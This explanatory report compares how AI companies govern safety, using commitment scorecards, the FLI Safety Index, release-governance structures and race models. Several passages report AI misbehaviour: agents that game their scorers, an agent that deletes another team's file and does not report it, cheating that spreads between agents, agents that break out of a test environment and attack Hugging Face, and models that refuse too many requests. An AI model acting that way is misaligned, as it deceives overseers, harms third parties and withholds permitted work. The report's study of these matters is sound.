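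Points given by default also change the overall scores. Half of the companies had no models that made sound or images, and they received all four points for marking AI-made content. Seven of Palantir's 14 points came this way. Palantir scored 30% on the 23 actions that applied to it, compared with 47% on the full list. Leaving out whatever doesn't apply is usually fairer, and a scorer should at least report both figures.

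### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence. They accepted only what a company had deliberately published about itself, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This treats companies equally, because any of them can raise its score by publishing more. But only one of the eight commitments included a promise to make information public, so companies did not break a promise by publishing nothing about the other seven.

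Leaving out Palantir, three of 15 companies published enough to pass on controlling access to their weights. Nothing in the public record shows that the other 12 let unauthorised staff reach theirs. If the three that passed told the truth, the number of companies that kept this promise could be anywhere from three to 15.

A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice if it would have had a good reason to mention it. Suppose that half of all companies have a certain practice, and that those without it never claim to have it. If 60% of the companies with the practice keep quiet about it, as they might with security, a silent company still has a 38% chance of having it. If only 5% keep quiet, the chance falls to about 5%. A company has little reason to keep quiet about a bug bounty, because a reward attracts no reports if nobody has heard of it. Eight of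 the 16 companies scored zero on that promise, and most of them probably had no suitable programme.

Even for security, secrecy is a weaker excuse for not disclosing than it seems. At least one company met each of the three criteria on protecting model weights without revealing enough to guide a thief, so Wang and colleagues think others could disclose as much. But rewarding disclosure also creates a partly bad incentive, because a company that had scored zero on these criteria could gain ten percentage points overall by publishing one page about its access controls, secure storage and insider-threat programme, without changing anything it does.

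Anyone who repeats the exercise should therefore record each promise as kept, broken or unknown, and ask the company about the unknowns. A company's refusal to answer a specific question is better evidence than missing information on its website.

The results fit the idea that companies do most where customers can see it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk listed in the commitments, and only those two showed a lasting arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

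### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, and Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored 13%. Apple had about five months to act and publish before the cut-off, while the others had at least 15, so its score is not a good measure of its character. A fair comparison would score every company the same number of months after it signed.

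The two groups from 2023 signed only two months apart, so lack of time does not explain the gap between them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments already fit the early group's business better. The White House had invited the leading developers of the time, and the commitments describe the work such developers do. Inflection, the only early signatory that was no longer a leading developer by the end of 2024, scored 37%, while the other six averaged 74%.

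Those six were also the only signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership by itself earned a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for joining a body that shares information on risks. The rest of the gap may exist only because large developers join such bodies and also publish more, so it is weak evidence that membership improves conduct.

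### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, journalism, safety benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

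The last column of the table is a recalculation that leaves out existential safety, the domain about controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It converts the letter grades to numbers on the American scale, where B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average without existential safety |
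|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.26 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.14 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.26 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.68 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.82 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.54 |
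| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.28 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.14 |

Letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so its drop from a C+ in the previous edition may reflect a tiny change in its score. Changes to the Index may also have contributed, since the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use.

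Several domains mix different things. "Current harms" combines benchmark scores with privacy, military contracts and the company's record of incidents. xAI failed it partly because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Under "safety frameworks", Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- even though neither had published a framework, because reviewers gave some credit for their safety teams and for signing other commitments. A reader who cares about one risk will learn more from the reviewers' comments than from the grade.

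The four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not answer the survey. It was the first time xAI had not responded since the Index began. Not answering lowers a company's score in two ways, because reviewers have less evidence to give credit for and because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Careless companies may also have less to report. We can't tell from the grades which effect is larger, so the low scores are stronger evidence of poor transparency than of poor practice.

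Companies rarely disclose how they protect model weights, which is why Wang and colleagues gave so many zeros and why the institute left weight protection out of the Index. This avoids penalizing companies for keeping security details private, but it also means that a developer with terrible security could rank first. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

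### Objections to the Index

The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Axios pointed out that several of its reviewers share its concerns, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of its previous edition, quotes Russell as wanting proof that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. The institute replies in effect that it chose reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, but reviewers with no financial stake in a question can still have firm views on it.

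Strict reviewers would lower every company's grade without changing the ranking. A shared outlook might change the ranking if it led reviewers to favour companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe. The choice of indicators leans that way, since one of them is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

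Removing existential safety, where such views should matter most, barely changes the ranking. Only Z.ai and Alibaba swap places, because of rounding. Their published scores differ by 0.01, and Alibaba would already be ahead if one averaged all six letter grades. The order at the top also holds if one counts only risk assessment and current harms, which cover what companies have done more than what they have promised. On those two, Anthropic averages 2.50, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie at 2.15, and Meta follows at 1.00.

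So the ranking does not depend on the most speculative domain. It may still depend on the panel, because the same group graded the other five domains. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell whether one severe reviewer accounts for a company's F. But it publishes the evidence it gave the panel, so a group with different views could grade the same material. That would be a much better test than any recalculation.

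Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the Index penalises companies with open models, whose customers decide how to adapt them and can "build in the specific safety controls their context requires". It added that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is a risk of its own. The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public.

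But most of the indicators apply to open and closed models alike. A company that publishes weights can still test for dangerous abilities first, and arguably has more reason to, since it cannot take the model back. It can also protect whistleblowers and publish a safety framework, and Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish the weights of major models, and all three did better than Mistral on current harms.

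### Late and missing system cards

A promise to publish test results is easier to check than most, because anyone can see whether the document is online on the day of release. Three cases from 2025 show how companies can still dispute whether they kept such a promise.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google would publish the card when the model was generally available, and that it had already done its safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and did not plan one. Its spokesperson said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested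 the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations each depend on a definition. Google was on time if "release" means general availability, and OpenAI didn't have to publish a card if only frontier models need one. Each definition suits the company that relies on it. But people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and customers also build products on models that are not quite the best. An outsider should choose a definition before looking at the cases. A sensible one is that a card is due on the first day members of the public can use a model, whatever the company calls the release.

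Hendrycks's statement and the later card suggest that xAI had done at least some of the tests and was slow to publish the results. But a card that appears six weeks late cannot prove that the tests came before the release, so a good card should include its test dates.

A company can publish its system card on release day even if outside testing wasn't done early enough. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said that outsiders had finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company disclosed this timing, so OpenAI's rivals may have done no better.

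### Grades on paper and behaviour in tests

Companies' documents and grades matter only if they relate to how the models behave. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing evidence on this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports results from 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan writes and runs the benchmarks itself and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

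One benchmark measures reward hacking, where an AI agent cheats to complete a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was told to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file another team was using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeated each variant five times, and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

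| Company | Index grade, July 2026 | Share of runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The grades and the measurements broadly agree. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies with the best grades, made the seven models that cheated least, and xAI did badly on both. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found a similar division in July when it attacked four models' safeguards against misuse. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, but that it broke xAI's and Google's for under $300 each.

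Google is the exception, and it shows why a company's grade is a risky basis for choosing a model. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and more often than the model from xAI, a company with a failing grade. Both Gemini models come from one company with one safety framework, so the framework cannot explain the difference, though their training might. Google may not have broken any rule by releasing Gemini 3.8 Flash, because safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes and seldom limit everyday cheating. Customers therefore need results for the exact model they plan to use, and new results after each update, because rates can change between versions. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

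Small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal, so the model could be nearly as honest as OpenAI's best or about as prone to cheating as Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. It pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers.

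These rates also don't measure self-governance directly. A company might train an honest model skilfully but have poor rules for deciding what to release, and its next model might be worse. The Index and the tracker also cover different periods, since the Index's evidence ends in June and OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models in November. Agreement between the two is encouraging, but with so few companies it could easily be a coincidence.

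Companies increasingly have agents work together, which may also change how often they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer could therefore truthfully report a very low cheating rate for an agent working alone and still leave a customer badly misinformed about how agents behave in a team.

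## How cost and competition cut into safety work

How far cost weakens a company's safety work depends on how much the work costs and on what the company's rivals do.

### What safety work costs

Staff are the most obvious expense. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team had about 25 members when the company disbanded it the next year. Researchers now also direct AI agents that run up large computing bills, so headcount understates the cost. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents by mid-August, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million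 at the 90th percentile. These figures cover OpenAI's researchers in general, with no separate figure for safety.

Safety researchers also need chips for their experiments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a company that puts half of its computing power into making its models more capable, 5% into safety and the rest into serving customers. The 5% is assumed rather than measured. But at any AI company, all three uses draw on the same chips, so more for safety means less for capabilities research or for paying customers.

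Security measures can delay a company's work as well as cost it money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that security was one reason for Anthropic's recent delay in training a new model, and that the company warned investors that safety measures might slow its revenue growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If a month's delay had set all of that growth back by a month, revenue for the quarter would have been roughly $2 billion lower. The real loss from a delay is probably smaller, because sales depend on much more than when one model is released. But customers who switch to a rival in the meantime may not come back.

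Strict safeguards can also cost sales. Customers complained that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models refused too many requests, and by September 2026 the company was trying to relax some safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had also required business customers to let it store their data so it could watch for misuse, but it later introduced a way to monitor use without storing the data. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems behind the company's difficult third quarter.

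### Why both companies skip the tests

A simple game shows how competition can turn these costs into a reason not to test. Two companies are about to release similar models. Without knowing what the other will do, each decides whether to test fully or skip testing. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 8 |
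| **A skips** | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by skipping, because skipping saves money and gets A to market first. If B skips, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 4, although both would have got 6 if they had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or thinks the tests are useless.

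Now suppose outsiders have a probability *p* of catching a company that skips testing, which then pays a penalty *F*, such as a fine or a lost contract. Skipping therefore costs the company *pF* on average. If its rival tests, the company gets 8 − *pF* from skipping and 6 from testing, so testing is better if *pF* is more than 2. If its rival skips, the company gets 4 − *pF* from skipping and 3 from testing, so testing is better if *pF* is more than 1. Testing is better in both cases only if *pF* is more than 2.

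A penalty below that level can still have an effect. If *pF* is 1.5, a company does best to skip testing when its rival tests (for a payoff of 6.5 rather than 6) and to test when its rival skips (3 rather than 2.5). The game can then settle with one company testing and the other skipping, even though the two are identical, so some of the variation in self-governance could arise without any difference in the companies' size, home country or convictions.

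Secrecy and weak outside review both lower *p*. Outsiders will probably miss a skipped test if they cannot see which tests a company ran, or if reviewers see only what the company chooses to show them. With a penalty of 10, *p* has to be above 20% to deter skipping a test. If secrecy cuts *p* to 5%, the penalty has to be above 40. Larger penalties can make up for poor detection only to a point, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

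Employees know more than outside reviewers, but companies can discourage them from speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

### What the game leaves out

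Companies release models repeatedly, which gives them a chance to cooperate. Suppose each company tests until its rival skips testing once, and then never tests again. A company that skips first gets 8 instead of 6 in that round, but 4 instead of 6 in every later round. Testing is the better choice as long as the company values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if rivals can tell when a company has skipped, so secrecy makes cooperation harder too.

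The game also leaves out reputation and customers who will pay for safety. If a reputation for testing brought in extra business worth more than 2, companies would test even with no penalty for skipping it. But buyers would have to know which company had tested, and they mostly cannot tell.

Liability works like *F*, up to the limit of what the company and its insurers can pay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The payoffs also count only effects on the two companies. If skipping tests harms the public, the outcome in which both skip is worse for society than two scores of 4 suggest.

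### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race between any number of teams. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ* and can choose any level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which runs from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

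If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if this is 1 or more. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams choose full safety. Teams cut safety even though the winner gets nothing from a disaster, so making companies suffer from their own accidents may not be enough to stop them racing.

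This race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's skill. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues are describing knowledge of teams' abilities, so their result is not an argument against publishing which safety tests a company ran, which makes a skipped test easier to catch.

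Knowing rivals' abilities can even help safety if companies have time to react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, they can sustain restraint, and racing is no longer stable. In between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until release, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. AI companies release models often and watch each other closely, so this model seems to describe them better than one in which each team chooses its level of safety once.

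Gan's model suggests that one company can achieve little alone. In it, three companies progress from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on research, it takes 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%. If all three race but devote 25% of their computing power to safety, the probability is still 53.6%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario or assumed them, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

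These models assume that companies calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in a simple race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but behaviour was about the same at 60% and 90%.

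In an unplanned analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests, since race position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two most detailed models. The participants were playing a short game, not running companies, but the results are a reason to doubt that a slightly larger penalty would make everyone switch to testing, as it does in the payoff table.

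### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Its sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who called the shorter schedule "reckless".

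OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the number of days, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But it doesn't address another complaint in the report, that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. These tests need custom data and outside experts, and can involve fine-tuning a model (giving it extra training) to see how dangerous it could become. The Decoder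 adds that OpenAI sometimes tested unfinished versions of a model. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said these versions were nearly identical to the final ones.

The following week, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Obsolete reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but pointed out that OpenAI had quietly dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models. OpenAI said that no standard required such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

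In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. But a company can rush a wide range of tests, and the ranking does not show how long testers had.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised that over the following four years the work would get 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". It disbanded the team in May 2024. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though its total budget was far below the promised level.

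The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove while the team existed. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise was also less generous than it sounded if it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for AI companies in general, 20% of the July 2023 amount would have been only 5% of the total a year later and 1.25% after two years. A promise of a fixed share of all computing power, reported every quarter, would have been much easier to check.

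OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They said they would emphasize testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones.

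Competition for chips within the company is a likely reason for the refusals, but office politics may also have contributed. Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team began.

Fortune (2024) named eight more safety staff who left OpenAI later in 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman, who went to Anthropic. Departures are a poor measure of how much safety work gets done, because the company may replace the people who leave, or they may join a rival's safety team. The number of safety staff and their share of computing power are better measures. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter in 2024, so it could readily have given the safety team's share to an investor or regulator who asked.

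### When companies accepted the cost

In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, from general release and let partners use it to find and fix security flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. Limiting access gave software makers time to repair their products, but Anthropic gave up the sales a general release would have brought.

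The sacrifice was limited, because Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, that June, and the publicity about Mythos may have helped to sell it. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic did not choose that interruption, so it is not evidence of whether the company is willing to give up revenue for safety.

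The dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost the contract. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company has warned investors of "significant reputational harm" whatever the result, and has said that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

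Anthropic kept its position after the government showed how much it would cost, which short-term profit can't easily explain. But it was refusing two particular uses, not military work in general. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later faced questions about its possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's AI system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. A company that doesn't know how a customer uses its model can't be sure its limits are working.

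OpenAI has accepted delays too. In 2026 a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some training in response. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote soon afterwards that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", as Kahn reports. A pause after a public incident is weaker evidence of restraint than one before it, because the company then also has a reputation to repair.

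Companies give up much less by making general statements in favour of slowing down. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each of these statements depended on several leading companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms everyone could verify. In the payoff table, this is like offering to test if the other company does. Such an offer could help bring about an agreement, but it doesn't commit any company to act until an agreement exists.

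### Commercial pressure or a change of mind

A company that weakens a safeguard may be saving money, or it may have learned that the safeguard was not worth having. Timing can help outsiders tell the difference. A change based on what the company has learned should follow new evidence about the risk, while a change made under commercial pressure is more likely to come just before a launch or after a rival's. Honest revisions should also sometimes make the rules more expensive to follow, so outsiders have good reason to be suspicious if every revision saves money.

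OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team looks more like a change of priorities than a change of view. When OpenAI announced the team, it described superintelligent AI as a possible threat to human existence, but within a year it was refusing the team's requests for chips. Altman and Brockman did not set out their preference for testing current models until after the team had gone. The evidence on why testing was shortened is more mixed. Sources blamed competition, but better tools could have saved some of the time. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing evidence that tests of fine-tuned models reveal little that other tests miss.

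Anthropic relaxed some safeguards on Mythos and Fable partly because customers complained. The decision may still have been right, since blocking harmless requests annoys customers without protecting anyone. Anthropic could show whether it removed only unnecessary refusals by publishing the share of dangerous requests its filters stopped before and after the change.

Sometimes commercial pressure is what changes a company's view. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. A company can sincerely believe that restraint is pointless because its rivals will race anyway. But company A in the payoff table also skips when it expects B to skip, so a sincere belief doesn't show that the decision is good for anyone else.

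Competition explains the similarities in how companies have changed better than it explains the differences between them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta compete for many of the same customers, and all four weakened their promises to pause. xAI competes in that market too, yet its grade is far below Anthropic's. Weak penalties could lead some companies to be careful and similar ones to be careless, but so could their leaders' convictions, and Anthropic's conduct towards the Pentagon suggests that convictions matter. The effect of competition would be easier to measure if system cards recorded the hours people spent on tests as well as the dates. Outsiders could then check whether a company tests less when a rival is about to release a model.

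## Who inside the company can delay or stop a release

Suppose a tester finds two days before a launch that a new model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. Whether the launch goes ahead depends on who hears about the result and what they are allowed to do.

An outsider can trace a release decision by following a test result through the company. They can start with who ran the test and who manages the testers, because a tester whose manager is responsible for the launch date has a reason to stay quiet about a problem. They can then find out who receives the full result and who gets only a summary, who approves the release, who can overrule that person, and whether the board hears of a problem before or after the launch.

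The outcome when nobody acts also matters. If a committee has to approve each release, a late report delays the launch, but if it only has a veto, the launch goes ahead unless the committee learns of the problem in time and objects. Warnings may also fail to reach the board. For example, if three managers in a row each forwarded serious concerns 80% of the time (an invented figure), only about 51% of those concerns would reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Testers should therefore be able to contact the board directly.

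### What four companies have published

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards. It then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject this advice. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place.

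OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, can be overruled by the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. This power is more than a voluntary promise, because an agreement with California's attorney general, made when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, explicitly lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee also became more independent when Altman left it in September 2024.

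The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, welcomed this but pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The group also found no evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff.

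The start of the process has become harder to trace. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, which anyone tracing a release now has to identify. In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU law. This document refers readers to the older, voluntary framework for details of how the company governs deployment. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI could face penalties in California for breaking the newer framework, which therefore has more legal force than the older one, though it contains less about who decides.

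At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, the officer who approves releases also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees its resources and receives complaints that the company has broken it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewers do not judge whether its decisions were sound.

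KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's power over releases is unclear. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions.

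Google DeepMind and Meta have published less. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer. Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for staff to report catastrophic dangers to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's description does not mention the board.

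| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts | Internal governance body | Unclear |
| Who approves | Chief executive or a designated alternative | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body, but its independence from executives is unclear | Senior managers |
| Who else can stop it | The foundation's safety committee | Board and trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Unclear | Unclear |
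| When directors hear | The committee reviews major releases | After executives approve a Risk Report | Unclear | Unclear |

A company listed as "unclear" may still have someone with the power to delay or stop a release. Any company's board can put pressure on its executives or replace them. But without a published procedure, outsiders can't tell whether directors would hear of a problem in time.

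### What safety staff have said about their work

Formal powers achieve little if staff rarely pass bad news upwards. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in industry. They found that companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure and that staff incentives seldom matched the companies' stated aims.

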